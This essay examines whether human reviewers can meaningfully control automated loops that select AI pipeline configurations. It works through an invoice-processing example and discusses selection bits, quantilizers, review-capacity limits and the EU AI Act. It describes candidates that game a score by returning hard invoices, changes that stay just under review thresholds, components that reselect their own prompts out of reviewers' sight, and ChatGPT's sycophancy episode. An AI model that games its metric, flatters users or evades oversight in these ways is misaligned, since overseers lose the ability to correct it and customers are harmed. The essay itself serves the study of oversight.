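# Human reviewers in AI selection loops: how many decisions they can make, and whether competition removes them

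## Selection loops and the proposal to let people choose

In a selection loop, a program generates versions of an AI system, scores each on a test, and uses the best one as the starting point for the next round. Language models can now write the new versions, so a loop can run through hundreds or thousands of them with nobody watching. One proposal for keeping this process within limits is to have a person make the final decision about which version goes into use.

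The system is usually a pipeline of AI components that each do one narrow job and together deliver a service. For example, a firm that processes supplier invoices for other companies might use four components. The first reads the scanned page, the second extracts the supplier, the amount and the due date, and the third compares these with the purchase order. The fourth either schedules the payment or sends the invoice back.

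A configuration is the complete set of models, prompts, tools, data sources, permissions and connections that a pipeline uses. Commercial products already let engineers store and swap configurations. *AgentCore optimization*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud-computing company, AWS, describes "configuration bundles" for AI agents (language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps). A bundle is a fixed, numbered snapshot of an agent's standing instructions, model identifiers and tool descriptions, and customers can replace it without redeploying the agent's code.

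The number of possible configurations multiplies with each added component. The invoice firm has four components and ten models to choose from for each, which gives 10,000 configurations even before any prompt is changed. The experiments in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) covered spaces from 18 configurations (three methods times six models) to more than 10,000. In the smallest spaces, every configuration can be tested. In the larger ones, a search program has to pick which to try, and each configuration it proposes is a candidate until someone puts it into use. According to *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of the field, such a search needs candidates that run, a score reliable enough to tell them apart, and a space in which most candidates make sense, since otherwise the budget is spent on broken ones.

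Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, ran 1,701 searches of this kind and kept the intermediate results. Optimizers like this normally return a single winner and discard more than 95% of the workflows they evaluate. In each round, the program picks a parent from the four best workflows so far, with some randomness so that the search does not settle too early. A language model reads the parent's code and score history and proposes an edit, such as an extra checking step or a more specific prompt. The program then runs the edited workflow on 20 puzzles whose answers a computer can verify, and records the score and the cost. Each search lasts 20 rounds. Together the searches produced 28,568 working workflows and cost about $4,454, roughly 13 cents for each workflow tested.

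### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argues that a highly capable AI system need not be a single agent with its own goals, though writers on advanced AI have often assumed it must be. He calls his alternative model comprehensive AI services. Drexler argues that people want AI for particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that no one job requires every competence. A collection of bounded services can therefore provide general capability without including a general agent. His standard example is machine translation, where the task ends once the system has translated the text. Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) of the report notes similarly that a program that translated far better than any human would still be a translation app, with no wish to take over the world or even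 to get better at translating.

The pool also contains services that develop other services. Their tasks include interpreting what people ask for, suggesting designs, and building, testing, monitoring and upgrading systems. Drexler keeps the system that develops a service separate from the service itself, so a deployed translator has no means of rewriting itself and engineers can test it at length before release. AI can then help make better AI faster without any component modifying itself. He also does not accept that a large enough set of services must amount to one agent. Services can compete for a task or criticise each other's proposals, and a client can consult one and then its rival. Alexander found much of this convincing but still expected pressure to build general agents eventually, because they would be more effective.

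The invoice pipeline fits the model well, with its four narrow components and a separate program to develop them. Repeated selection by one score can still make the four behave like a single optimizer. Each round keeps whichever change raised the score, regardless of which component changed or why the change helped, and the next round builds on it. After fifty rounds, the prompts, models and permissions may fit together as if one designer had set out to raise the score, even though no component has that goal. This pressure on the whole pipeline is called system-level optimization.

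Drexler warned that coupled services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and that no clear line separates deliberate goal-seeking from reactions shaped by blind evolution. His main reassurance is that optimization also narrows what a system can do, just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. By his own account, this lowers risk when the objective is bounded and penalizes side effects as well as resource use, but a score of invoices per dollar penalizes only resource use.

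Scores can also mislead for reasons unrelated to a model's ability at the task. In one test series in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, two models wrote their requests to use tools in a format that the surrounding software never acted on. Every configuration that combined those models with one particular tool-using method scored zero, and the search dropped all of those configurations after the first generation.

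The proposal is that machines generate candidate configurations and a person chooses which one to use. The argument is that if no candidate can enter service or start the next round without that choice, the system can improve no faster than people select, and only in directions they have selected.

A later essay by Drexler comes close to this proposal. In his "open agency", generative models produce many different plans, critics help select among them, and most plans are discarded. Task-bound agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and people direct the whole process over time. Drexler notes that capable models could in principle fill any of these roles, including selection. The proposal is stricter because it reserves one role for a human.

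### One week at the invoice firm

Suppose the firm runs its search every week. The program generates 10,000 configurations, scores them by invoices handled per dollar, and forwards the best eight to a reviewer. The reviewer picks one, which goes into use on Monday and becomes the starting point for the next search.

Suppose 900 of every 1,000 invoices are routine and cost 2 cents each to process. The other 100 are difficult because the scan is poor, the total does not match the order, or the purchase-order number is missing. They need a stronger model and several passes, so they cost 9 cents per invoice. The table compares the current configuration with two of the week's eight candidates.

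| Configuration | Cost of 900 routine invoices | Cost of 100 difficult invoices | Score (invoices handled per dollar) | Invoices actually processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use now | $18.00 | $9.00 | 37.0 | 1,000 |
| Candidate 3: cheaper model for routine pages | $16.20 | $9.00 | 39.7 | 1,000 |
| Candidate 5: returns anything unclear at first reading | $18.00 | $1.00 | 52.6 | 900 |

Candidate 3 is a real but modest improvement of about 7%. Candidate 5 scores 42% better than the present configuration but does the job worse. Its only change is a sentence in the fourth component's prompt, telling it to send back any invoice whose details it cannot confirm at the first attempt. The firm's software counts an invoice as handled once its case is closed, and closing a case by rejection costs a cent. Nothing has malfunctioned, because the fourth component always had permission to return invoices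 and now does so more often.

The reviewer sees eight rows with candidate 5 at the top and no error message pointing to the problem. To catch it, the reviewer has to check something other than the score, such as the share of invoices returned or a sample of the returned invoices. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities to continuously improve agents* (2026) describes failures of this type as the most dangerous, because they "look fine on dashboards" and often come to light weeks later through customer complaints.

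If the reviewer picks candidate 5, the next 10,000 configurations start from it. A variant that also returns invoices in foreign currencies will probably score higher, and one that returns handwritten invoices too will probably score higher still. Within a few months the firm could have a very cheap pipeline that handles only easy invoices, while its customers do the rest by hand. Picking candidate 3 avoids this for a week, but next week's search may well find the same trick in different words because the score has not changed. A careful reviewer would also ask for a new score that penalizes every wrongly returned invoice, which is a second human decision, separate from the choice among the eight.

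### Searches already running

Ten thousand candidates a week is more than most published searches test. *HarnessFlow* (2026), which searches over the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions, allows 15 attempts per run, and the larger searches in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* ran for five generations of twelve candidates. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since 10,000 tests would come to about $1,300 at the 13 cents per test that Cadet and colleagues paid. Invoices might well cost more to test than puzzles, though.

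Giving people a shortlist is also realistic. The search in *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026) returns a set of recommended configurations with different trade-offs between quality and cost. On one benchmark in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, the shortlist had four configurations, including one with 86% correct answers and another with 84% at about a seventh of the price. Someone has to decide whether the extra two percentage points are worth the higher price.

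Amazon sells a selection loop, as defined above, with a person in that position. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore launches capabilities for optimizing agent performance in preview* (AWS, 2026) describes a service that studies records of an agent's past runs and writes improved instructions and tool descriptions. Customers can test these on prepared cases and then on a share of live traffic, and they must approve every recommendation before it ships. According to AWS's *Introducing the agent performance loop*, customers also decide when to ask for a recommendation and which measure it should improve. In the same post, AWS says it wants to build a "flywheel" in which each winning configuration becomes the new baseline, its records feed the next cycle, and the process runs "with less effort" over time. The effort AWS hopes to save presumably includes some of the customer's.

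Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, removed the person from inside the loop. In March 2026 he left a coding agent running for two days to improve the training of a small language model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. In each experiment, the agent changed the training code, trained the model for about five minutes and measured how well it predicted text. According to VentureBeat, the agent then applied a mechanical rule, keeping the change if the result improved and otherwise reverting it, and repeated this cycle 126 times in one overnight run.

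People made their decisions before Karpathy's experiment began. The *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026) explains that a person wrote the instructions, and that the data-preparation file stayed fixed to keep results comparable. The person instructed the agent never to stop and ask a human, according to the notes published as *karpathy/autoresearch*. This was reasonable for that experiment because the agent worked on 630 lines of code for a model that served no customers, and a bad change wasted five minutes. Karpathy expects every leading AI company to work similarly at far larger scale, with agents promoting the best ideas to ever bigger models while "humans (optionally) contribute on the edges."

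The invoice firm's reviewer has a week to choose among eight candidates for one pipeline. A larger company might run forty pipelines and finish a search on each of them every hour. Can people keep up with that pace and still notice a candidate like candidate 5? And will developers keep human reviewers if a rival saves time and the reviewer's salary by putting the top-scoring candidate straight into use?

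## What a human choice limits

If the reviewer at the invoice firm has enough time to do the job, the weekly choice could limit three things. It could limit the rate of selection, because the next search cannot begin until someone has chosen. It could limit the direction, because which configuration wins depends partly on the reviewer's own aims. It could also limit errors, if the reviewer spots a candidate that scores well but does the job badly. Any one of these limits can hold without the other two, so each needs its own argument.

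### Rate, direction and errors

A reviewer who picks the top candidate on the list every Monday limits the loop to 52 rounds a year. The same candidates would win without the reviewer, including the one that saves money by sending back difficult invoices. A timer that released the top candidate every Monday would limit the rate just as well.

A firm could also catch errors without limiting anything else. For example, a tester could spend the week running candidates on old invoices and deleting any that return an invoice wrongly. The search would never wait for the tester, and the program would always take the highest-scoring candidate that remained, so the tester would have no say over which sound candidate won.

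A person can direct a search without limiting its rate much. Woolley and Stanley (2012), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, evolved small neural networks that steer simulated robots through mazes. The mazes contain dead ends near the goal, so a program that rewards closeness to the goal drives the robots into them. In Woolley and Stanley's system, a person looks at a panel of robot behaviours, picks a promising one, and can then start a burst of automated search for behaviours unlike those already found. The person made only a few choices, and the program did most of the exploring. The combined search did three to four times better than the same kind of search with nobody involved, and it was eight to ten times faster by the clock.

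The best-known evidence that people can supply a direction comes from Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016. Visitors saw 15 computer-generated pictures, picked the ones they liked, and got 15 new pictures that were random variations on their choice. Nobody set an overall goal. Over 74 generations, a series of users arrived at a picture of a skull. Woolley and Stanley then gave the finished skull to the same evolutionary algorithm as a target and scored each picture by its resemblance to it. In 20 runs of 30,000 generations each, the algorithm never reproduced the skull. They think this is because the skull's ancestors did not look like skulls, so the algorithm discarded them when it selected for resemblance. Visitors had kept them because they looked interesting.

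Later programs have done better. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) note in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* that adding a search for diversity helps, and a different training method with a fixed network design reproduces the human pictures well. The 20 failed runs are therefore evidence about one algorithm with a misleading score, and machines can find skulls by other methods.

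Earle and colleagues also rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models choosing in place of the visitors, while keeping the picture generator almost the same. The models again chose among 15 pictures, for 20 generations per session and 2,000 sessions per run. They scored 0.087 on how well their collection covered recognisable objects, close to the human 0.089 and above the 0.080 for random choice. On visual variety they scored 0.614, barely above random choice (0.612) and well below the human collection (0.681), because they had published dozens of slight variations on the same few fox and fishbone shapes. Giving the models up to 1,000 different personalities raised visual variety to 0.665, but 10–20% of the pictures were then uninterpretable patterns. These results come mostly from one 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models may choose differently, but they show clearly that who chooses affects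 which pictures the search produces.

Picbreeder also shows that a limit on the rate of human decisions may constrain a search only weakly. People tire of this sort of work, and a typical session lasts only 10 to 20 generations. But the site let each visitor continue from pictures that others had published, so the search as a whole went on for years.

### Counting selection in bits

How much of the selecting does the invoice firm's reviewer do, and how much does the program do? Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a unit that helps to answer this. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he starts by ranking every possible outcome from best to worst according to the preferences of whoever or whatever is choosing. The next step is to count the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and to divide by the total. The smaller this fraction,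 the harder the outcome was to hit by luck. The base-2 logarithm of the fraction's reciprocal gives the answer in bits:

bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

Getting the best of eight outcomes takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and getting one of the best two takes log₂ (8/2) = 2 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of outcomes that qualify. Bits of selection are calculated the same way for a choice among candidates.

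Selecting one candidate from 10,000 takes log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. The program cuts the 10,000 to eight, a factor of 1,250, which supplies 10.3 bits. The reviewer then picks one of the eight, which supplies at most 3 bits. Over 50 weekly rounds the loop applies 664 bits of selection, of which the program supplies 514 and the reviewer at most 150. The split depends on the length of the shortlist.

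| Candidates on the shortlist | Program's bits per round | Reviewer's maximum per round | Reviewer's maximum over 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.3 | 1.0 | 50 |
| 8 | 10.3 | 3.0 | 150 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 332 |
| 10,000 (no shortlist) | 0 | 13.3 | 664 |

A reviewer with 150 bits could in principle steer a lot, since 50 choices among eight options allow about 10⁴⁵ different sequences. The Picbreeder skull took at most 289 bits, if users picked one picture out of 15 in each of the 74 generations. The automated runs made selections for 30,000 generations each and still failed. The number of bits measures how strongly a process selects, but not whether it selects for the right thing.

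The figures for the invoice firm also overstate the reviewer's share of the selection, because they treat the 10,000 candidates as a neutral starting point. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, makes this assumption explicit by calling for a "default distribution", meaning the probability of each outcome if nobody optimizes. When a language model can see past scores as it proposes edits, as in the searches by Cadet and colleagues, the machine has done much of its selecting before anyone counts the candidates, so its share is larger than 10.3 bits out of 13.3.

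### Four reviewers

Three bits is also only a maximum, and a real choice may use very little of it. Four imaginary reviewers who all sign off every week illustrate this.

A reviewer who always picks the top-scoring option adds no direction to the selection, because anyone who knows the scores can predict the choice perfectly. The score determines all 13.3 bits of the selection, but the loop still has to wait until Monday for the reviewer to choose.

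Another reviewer chooses by rolling an eight-sided die. Nobody can predict the choice from the scores, but it doesn't reflect any human aim either. Rolling the die can still do some good. If the top-scoring candidate on each week's shortlist is disastrous, the top-score reviewer picks it in the first week, while the die-rolling reviewer has a one-in-eight chance of picking it each week.

Jessica Taylor turned this effect into a design for AI systems in 2015. Her "quantilizer" picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of its options. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) sets out the guarantee that Taylor proved. If some options carry a harm that the score leaves out, the expected harm of the quantilizer's pick is at most 1/*q* times the average across the whole pool. For a random pick from the best eight of 10,000, the limit is 1,250 times the average. For a reviewer who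 always takes the top score, it is 10,000 times, because all the harm in the pool could sit in the top-scoring candidate. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about language models that generate several answers and keep the one a scoring model rates highest. Always taking the top answer is preferable if the scoring model is accurate, but some softer rule gives a better balance if it is flawed.

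A factor of 1,250 is reassuring only if the average candidate is very safe. Carey adds that the guarantee disappears if hidden effects can be hugely good as well as hugely bad, since these may cancel out in the pool's average but not among the top scorers. Repetition also weakens the guarantee, because the factors multiply if the harm comes from a combination of changes made in different weeks. After two rounds, the bound is already about 1.6 million. If every shortlist includes one disastrous candidate, choosing by die each week gives about a 1 in 800 chance of avoiding them all for 50 weeks.

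A third reviewer can only approve or veto the program's top candidate. How much this limits the program depends on what happens after a veto. If the program then offers the next candidate on its list, and the reviewer can keep refusing until the preferred one comes up, the veto amounts to a full choice. If a veto leaves the present configuration in place for another week, the reviewer chooses only between new and old. That choice supplies at most one bit, and less on average unless approval and veto are equally likely. A reviewer who approves 95% of candidates supplies about 0.29 bits per decision, and one who approves 99% supplies about 0.08. Approval rates that high are common.

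The veto still works well against errors. A single rejection keeps the invoice-returning candidate out of service, and it protects the firm's customers equally well however few bits it contains. Consistent vetoes can also steer the loop by ruling out certain changes. If the reviewer rejects every candidate that returns more invoices than the current one, the loop cannot drift toward returning more invoices. However, the reviewer still cannot ask for something the program has not proposed.

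The last reviewer is careful and well informed, but all eight options on the shortlist return unclear invoices and differ only in how they word the instruction. The pipeline behaves the same way whichever one the reviewer picks. Because the list offers only one behaviour, the reviewer's choice contributes log₂ 1 = 0 bits to how the pipeline behaves.

Shortlists like this arise easily because a search that keeps building on its best results tends to produce similar candidates. In the user study in *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018), people tried to evolve a picture of a particular shoe over ten generations. Volunteers reported finding it within the first few generations, then continuing to choose among images that were "essentially the same" until they had completed all ten.

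Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, found the same problem in the mathematics of selection. Researchers often generate *n* answers from a language model and keep the best one. They had been measuring how far this shifts the model's output with the formula log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula gives only an upper limit. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers almost guarantees the good one, but the shift can't exceed one bit because there are only two possible answers, while the formula gives 8.5 bits. Likewise, a longer shortlist gives the reviewer more influence only if the additional candidates do something different.

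The reviewer at the invoice firm would be better off with four candidates that behave differently than with eight that behave alike. The reviewer also needs the option to reject them all. Without it, the reviewer has to accept a flaw whenever the program that draws up the list includes only candidates that have it.

### Judgment beyond the score

The relevant measure in all four cases is the conditional mutual information *I*(*C*; *J* | *S*), which is how much the reviewer's judgment *J* helps predict the choice *C* once the scores *S* are known. It is zero for the reviewer who takes the top score, because the scores alone predict the choice, and for the one who rolls a die, because neither scores nor judgment help predict the roll. With eight candidates, it is at most three bits.

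Nobody can observe a reviewer's judgment directly, but *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) tests whether an expert's decisions contain information about later outcomes that the algorithm's inputs do not. The paper applies the test to emergency-room physicians deciding whether to admit or discharge patients with acute bleeding in the gut, for whom a standard risk score exists. If the physicians relied only on the score's inputs, their decisions would be unrelated to outcomes among patients with similar inputs. The test gave strong evidence that decisions and outcomes were related, so the physicians were using information the score lacked.

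The invoice firm could do the same with its own records. It would compare candidates with similar scores and check whether the ones the reviewer picked caused fewer complaints than the ones the reviewer rejected. The firm would have to run some of the rejected candidates, and at one decision a week, a clear answer would take a long time.

Passing such a test is necessary for good judgment but does not prove it. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) applies the idea to college advisers who decide which students to help. An adviser may know of a family emergency that no database records, and that knowledge would show up in the test. So would help that changed students' chances without improving them. A reviewer at the invoice firm who favoured candidates that paid a relative's company first would also make choices that the score could not explain. The result would then reflect human aims, as the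 argument from direction requires, but they would be the wrong aims.

### Small choices with large effects

Even a reviewer who uses all three bits well has not limited what happens next. Bits measure how far a choice narrows the options, and a choice of only a few bits can have any consequence. In Yudkowsky's example, one bit is enough to set a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed.

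His measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so it leaves out how much better or worse one is than the next. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers several ways to include those differences, finds a flaw in each, and leaves the problem unsolved. In a comment on that essay, a reader describes two buttons side by side, one of which brings about the best possible world while the other produces a taco. Both take the same effort to press, but the measure assigns vastly more optimization to the first.

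John Wentworth, a researcher who studies the theory of agents, similarly asked whether a system that learns one more bit about its surroundings can do at most one more bit of optimization. In simple cases the answer is yes. For example, someone might have a button that switches a lamp in another room between on and off. If they don't know whether the lamp is on, they can't control whether it ends up lit. Looking through the door gives them one bit of information and full control of the lamp, which is also one bit.

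Wentworth conjectured that this held in general, but a counterexample proved him wrong. In it, a machine prints any million-bit message the user chooses if the user first enters a random 50-bit password, and otherwise prints only zeros. Someone without the password has about one chance in a quadrillion of guessing it, so their average control over the output is roughly a billionth of a bit. Someone who has seen the password controls all million bits, despite having learned only 50.

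The printing machine is consistent with a theorem from physics that appears to rule it out. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 1999) showed that each bit a controller gathers about a system can reduce the system's entropy, roughly the uncertainty about its state, by at most one bit beyond the most that a controller with no information could achieve from any starting condition. One possible starting condition for the printing machine is that the password is a fixed string which the uninformed controller happens to enter. The baseline therefore already includes setting all million bits, so the theorem does not limit what a person gains by learning a password they did not have.

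Fifty bits are powerful only if somebody has already built a machine that responds to them. Such locks are rare in nature, so the example may seem artificial, but they are common in software. Access keys, account permissions and connections to other systems all exist so that a short instruction can have a large effect, and permissions and connections are part of a configuration.

Suppose one of the week's eight candidates connects the invoice pipeline to a catalogue of 1,000 outside tools and lets each of the four components use any one of them. Picking it takes three bits, the same as picking a candidate with a cheaper model. Next week's search can then combine every choice of models with 1,000⁴, or a trillion, arrangements of tools, which adds about 40 bits to the search space. If one of the tools can change suppliers' bank details, any later candidate may use it, and the reviewer may never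 see another row that mentions the permission.

The reviewer has to approve every later candidate only as long as all the selecting happens in the weekly search. A candidate might include a component that tests variations of its own prompt every hour and keeps whichever scores best. If the reviewer approves it, the component can make 168 further selections before the following Monday, none of which will appear on a shortlist. A single approval could therefore remove the separation between a service and its developer that Drexler's model relies on.

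### The form of the bound that holds

Human selection limits how fast a system can improve only if there is a limit on how much each selection can change, and it limits the direction of improvement only if people don't simply choose whatever scores highest. The argument for the proposal was that a system can improve no faster than people select, and only in directions they have selected, even without these conditions.

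If every new starting point needs a human choice, and no other part of the system selects among versions of itself, then the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of human choices. In each round, the reviewer's judgment can add at most log₂ *m* bits, where *m* is the number of shortlisted candidates that differ in ways that matter. The limit on rounds applies even if the reviewer is careless, but a careless reviewer will add far fewer bits than the maximum.

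To limit the size of each step as well, the firm must fix what a single round may alter. It could let the search vary models and prompts, but require a separate decision to change permissions, tools, outside connections or the score itself. The fixed data-preparation file in Karpathy's experiment was a simple version of this. With these limits, 52 choices a year would mean at most 52 steps, all within a range the firm already knows. No step could give the next search new powers, but a bad one could still do harm, because a prompt alone was enough to make the pipeline return difficult invoices.

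The boundary also affects how reviewers should spend their time. Choosing between two cheaper models and deciding whether to connect the pipeline to a bank may each be a one-bit decision, but the second deserves far more time.

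## How many consequential decisions people can review

The firm's reviewer can spend hours on a decision about a bank connection and minutes on one about a cheaper model only if the reviewer can tell them apart before starting work. This sorting also determines how many decisions need careful review, and therefore largely whether people can keep up.

A decision is consequential if it selects a configuration that could materially change what a system does, whom it affects or what it can do. People can disagree about what counts as material, so a firm needs a test, and the test must be quicker than a full review to save time.

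### Five tests

To decide which changes people should review, a firm can start with whether it can undo them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and having people review actions that are irreversible, high-impact, external, novel or low-confidence. For a configuration change, the firm has to consider whether it can reverse the effects as well as the settings. An engineer can restore last week's prompt in a minute, but the firm may never recover a payment to the wrong supplier.

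A test of reach is based on how many people, how much money and which other systems a change affects before anyone could stop it. A new prompt has more reach if it runs on every invoice than if it runs only on one supplier's.

A permissions test checks whether the pipeline could do something it could not do before, such as edit suppliers' bank details. It is the easiest test to run because ordinary software can compare the permissions in two configurations. It would have flagged the candidate that gave the pipeline access to a catalogue of 1,000 outside tools.

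A test of the objective is whether the change alters the score. Every later round selects candidates by the score, so changing it affects more rounds than choosing a single candidate does.

The European Union's AI Act contains a legal version of the question. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "substantial modification" as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. According to the Commission's *Recital 128* page, a system changed in this way counts as new and needs a new assessment.

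The Act applies this test only to high-risk systems, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, so it probably doesn't cover a pipeline that pays invoices. The firm could still use the method by writing down what the pipeline is for and which risks the firm has checked, then comparing each proposed change with that document.

### Where the tests fail

Suppose the search makes a hundred changes, each making the pipeline return one more of every 1,000 invoices. After the last change, the pipeline returns 100 invoices per 1,000, the same result candidate 5 produced in one step. Yet each change looks trivial because the firm can undo it, it affects only one invoice in 1,000, and it doesn't change the permissions or the score.

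The legal test has the same gap. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), an issue paper for the think tank CERRE, suggests that regulators consider a periodic check of whether many minor updates have together become a substantial modification, though they should weigh this against the extra work for providers. The invoice firm could easily do something similar by comparing each new configuration with last year's as well as last week's. It would then see that the share of returned invoices had risen from zero to 10%.

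Two changes that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. Suppose the component that extracts amounts starts leaving the field blank, instead of guessing, when it cannot read a total. In another week, the component that checks purchase orders starts filling in blank amounts from the order, which helps with suppliers who charge a fixed monthly fee and print no total. The pipeline now pays every invoice whose total it cannot read at the ordered amount, whatever the supplier billed.

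OpenAI described a case like this after its April 2025 update to ChatGPT made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in its early assessment OpenAI said that together they may have caused the sycophancy.

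Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where four vendors each supply one AI system. One system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a routine update from its vendor makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Two other systems use these scores, one to suggest anaesthetic doses and the other to set alarm thresholds on the ward. Both may now receive scores outside the range their vendors tested. The ward system could start missing patients even though nobody has changed it.

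People can't feasibly review every combination of changes, since a hundred changes form 4,950 pairs. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the assembled system instead, because agents that pass their own tests can still fail as a group. Testing the whole system costs more than testing its parts. The same starting state can lead to different outcomes, so the firm has to repeat each test many times.

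The last hard case is a one-word edit to the payment component's prompt. The original instruction is to schedule a payment if the supplier and the amount match the order, and the search changes "and" to "or". The pipeline now pays any amount that a known supplier asks for. It also handles more invoices on the first attempt, so its score probably goes up.

| Test | A hundred small changes | Two changes that interact | "And" becomes "or" |
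|---|---|---|---|
| Can the firm undo the effects? | Yes, for each change | Yes, if it judges each alone | No, once wrong payments go out |
| How much does it reach? | One invoice in 1,000 each time | Only invoices with no amount | Every invoice |
| Does it add a permission? | No | No | No |
| Does it change the score? | No | No | No |
| Would it be a substantial modification, by analogy? | Probably not, one at a time | Unclear | Probably |

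None of the five tests reliably catches the first two cases if the firm reviews one change at a time. The one-word edit is easier to catch, but only with a broad rule. If the firm treats every prompt edit in the payment component as irreversible, it will flag this one along with dozens that only correct spelling. Schnurr gives a similar example from hiring, where a personnel department adjusts the weights that rank job applicants and lowers the shortlist cut-off. These adjustments may change the risks to applicants even though the code and training data stay the same.

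A sensible firm would use several tests and send a change to the reviewer if any of them flags it. It would also run each new configuration on a fixed set of old invoices to see what it does differently. Both precautions reduce the number of missed changes but increase the number the reviewer has to check.

### Sorting is part of selection

Whoever applies the tests decides which changes get a person's judgment. Suppose the firm lets its search propose 64 separate changes a week, and a sorting program labels 60 of them routine. The reviewer then makes four yes-or-no decisions, which supply at most four bits of selection. The score determines whether the firm adopts each of the other 60. If the program mislabels a consequential change as routine, the reviewer won't see it, however well they judge the four they receive.

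A fixed threshold is especially weak against a search. For example, a rule might send a change to the reviewer if it returns more than five extra invoices per 1,000. Returning invoices raises the score, so the highest-scoring changes that count as routine will tend to return exactly five. Selecting by score produces this result even if nobody programs the search to evade the rule. If one such change goes through each week, the pipeline matches candidate 5 after 20 weeks.

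People who sort also have their own interests. Schnurr points out that providers choose how broadly to define their first conformity assessment. With a broader definition, more later changes count as foreseen and therefore not as substantial modifications. A provider can also judge for itself that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human decision. The rules on substantial modification then don't apply unless an authority disagrees.

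The law's timing also gives operators of existing systems a good reason to describe every update as minor. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the obligations for most high-risk uses begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products on 2 August 2028. A system in service before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

The same 64 changes might produce four consequential decisions or forty, depending on the test used. A firm's claim that its reviewers are keeping up therefore means little unless the firm also explains how it decides which changes are consequential.

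### Load and capacity

With a fixed test, the firm can count its decisions and compare the work with the time available. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper about institutions such as patent offices, states the condition for careful review as

V × L ≤ C

Here V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. The review load is V × L. If it exceeds C, some items get no review or each gets less time, and more errors pass in either case.

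Naito divides L into three parts: working out what kind of statement an output makes, judging it by the standard for that kind, and acting on the judgment. He argues that more accurate models mostly reduce the time spent on judging. Acting takes as long as before, and people have more of it to do when they accept more outputs. At the invoice firm, rejecting candidate 5 takes a moment, but writing a better score afterwards could take days.

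Naito's main result assumes that load grows by a constant percentage each year, while capacity grows by a constant amount because the institution hires steadily. He proves that load eventually exceeds capacity under these conditions, however large the initial margin.

The proof needs only logarithms. Let *g* be the yearly growth rate of the load and *a* the yearly addition to capacity as a fraction of its starting level. Let *s* be the initial slack, which is capacity divided by load at the start. Load equals capacity at the time *t* when

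(1 + g)ᵗ = s(1 + at)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t ln(1 + g) = ln s + ln(1 + at)

The left side is a straight line that rises from zero. The right side starts higher, at ln *s*, but flattens out because the logarithm of a steadily growing number grows more and more slowly. The line therefore crosses the curve exactly once.

The equation also shows that slowing the growth of the load postpones the crossing more than adding reviewers does. Extra reviewers increase *s* or *a*, but both are inside logarithms, so even large increases postpone the crossing only a little. Slower growth reduces ln(1 + *g*), which multiplies *t* directly.

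Suppose the invoice firm now runs five pipelines, each with one consequential decision a week that takes two hours to review. The load is 10 hours a week, and one full-time reviewer has 40. If the load doubles every quarter, it reaches 20 hours after three months and 40 after six. A second reviewer raises the firm's capacity to 80 hours, which the load reaches after nine months.

| What the firm does | When load reaches capacity |
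|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months |
| Employs two reviewers from the start | 9 months |
| Buys tools that halve the time per decision | 9 months |
| Hires one more reviewer every quarter | about 13 months |
| Slows growth so that load doubles every six months | 12 months |
| Slows growth so that load doubles every year | 24 months |

The firm that hires every quarter has five reviewers by the time it runs out of capacity, and it has gained about seven months. The gain is this small partly because load grows so fast. Naito calculates that if load grows 30% a year, doubling capacity delays the shortfall by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the load delays it by 11.4 years. If capacity also grew by a percentage each year, load would overtake it only by growing faster. But the reviewing workforce would then have to grow as fast as AI output.

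Naito describes V × L ≤ C as an uncalibrated hypothesis, and nobody has measured volume, time per item and capacity together in a real institution. His simulations assume that volume grows by 10–27% a year and time per item by 10–40%. In the median run, an institution that relied on strengthening supervision ran out of capacity in year five, but this result follows from the assumed ranges. He has no direct evidence that time per item is growing.

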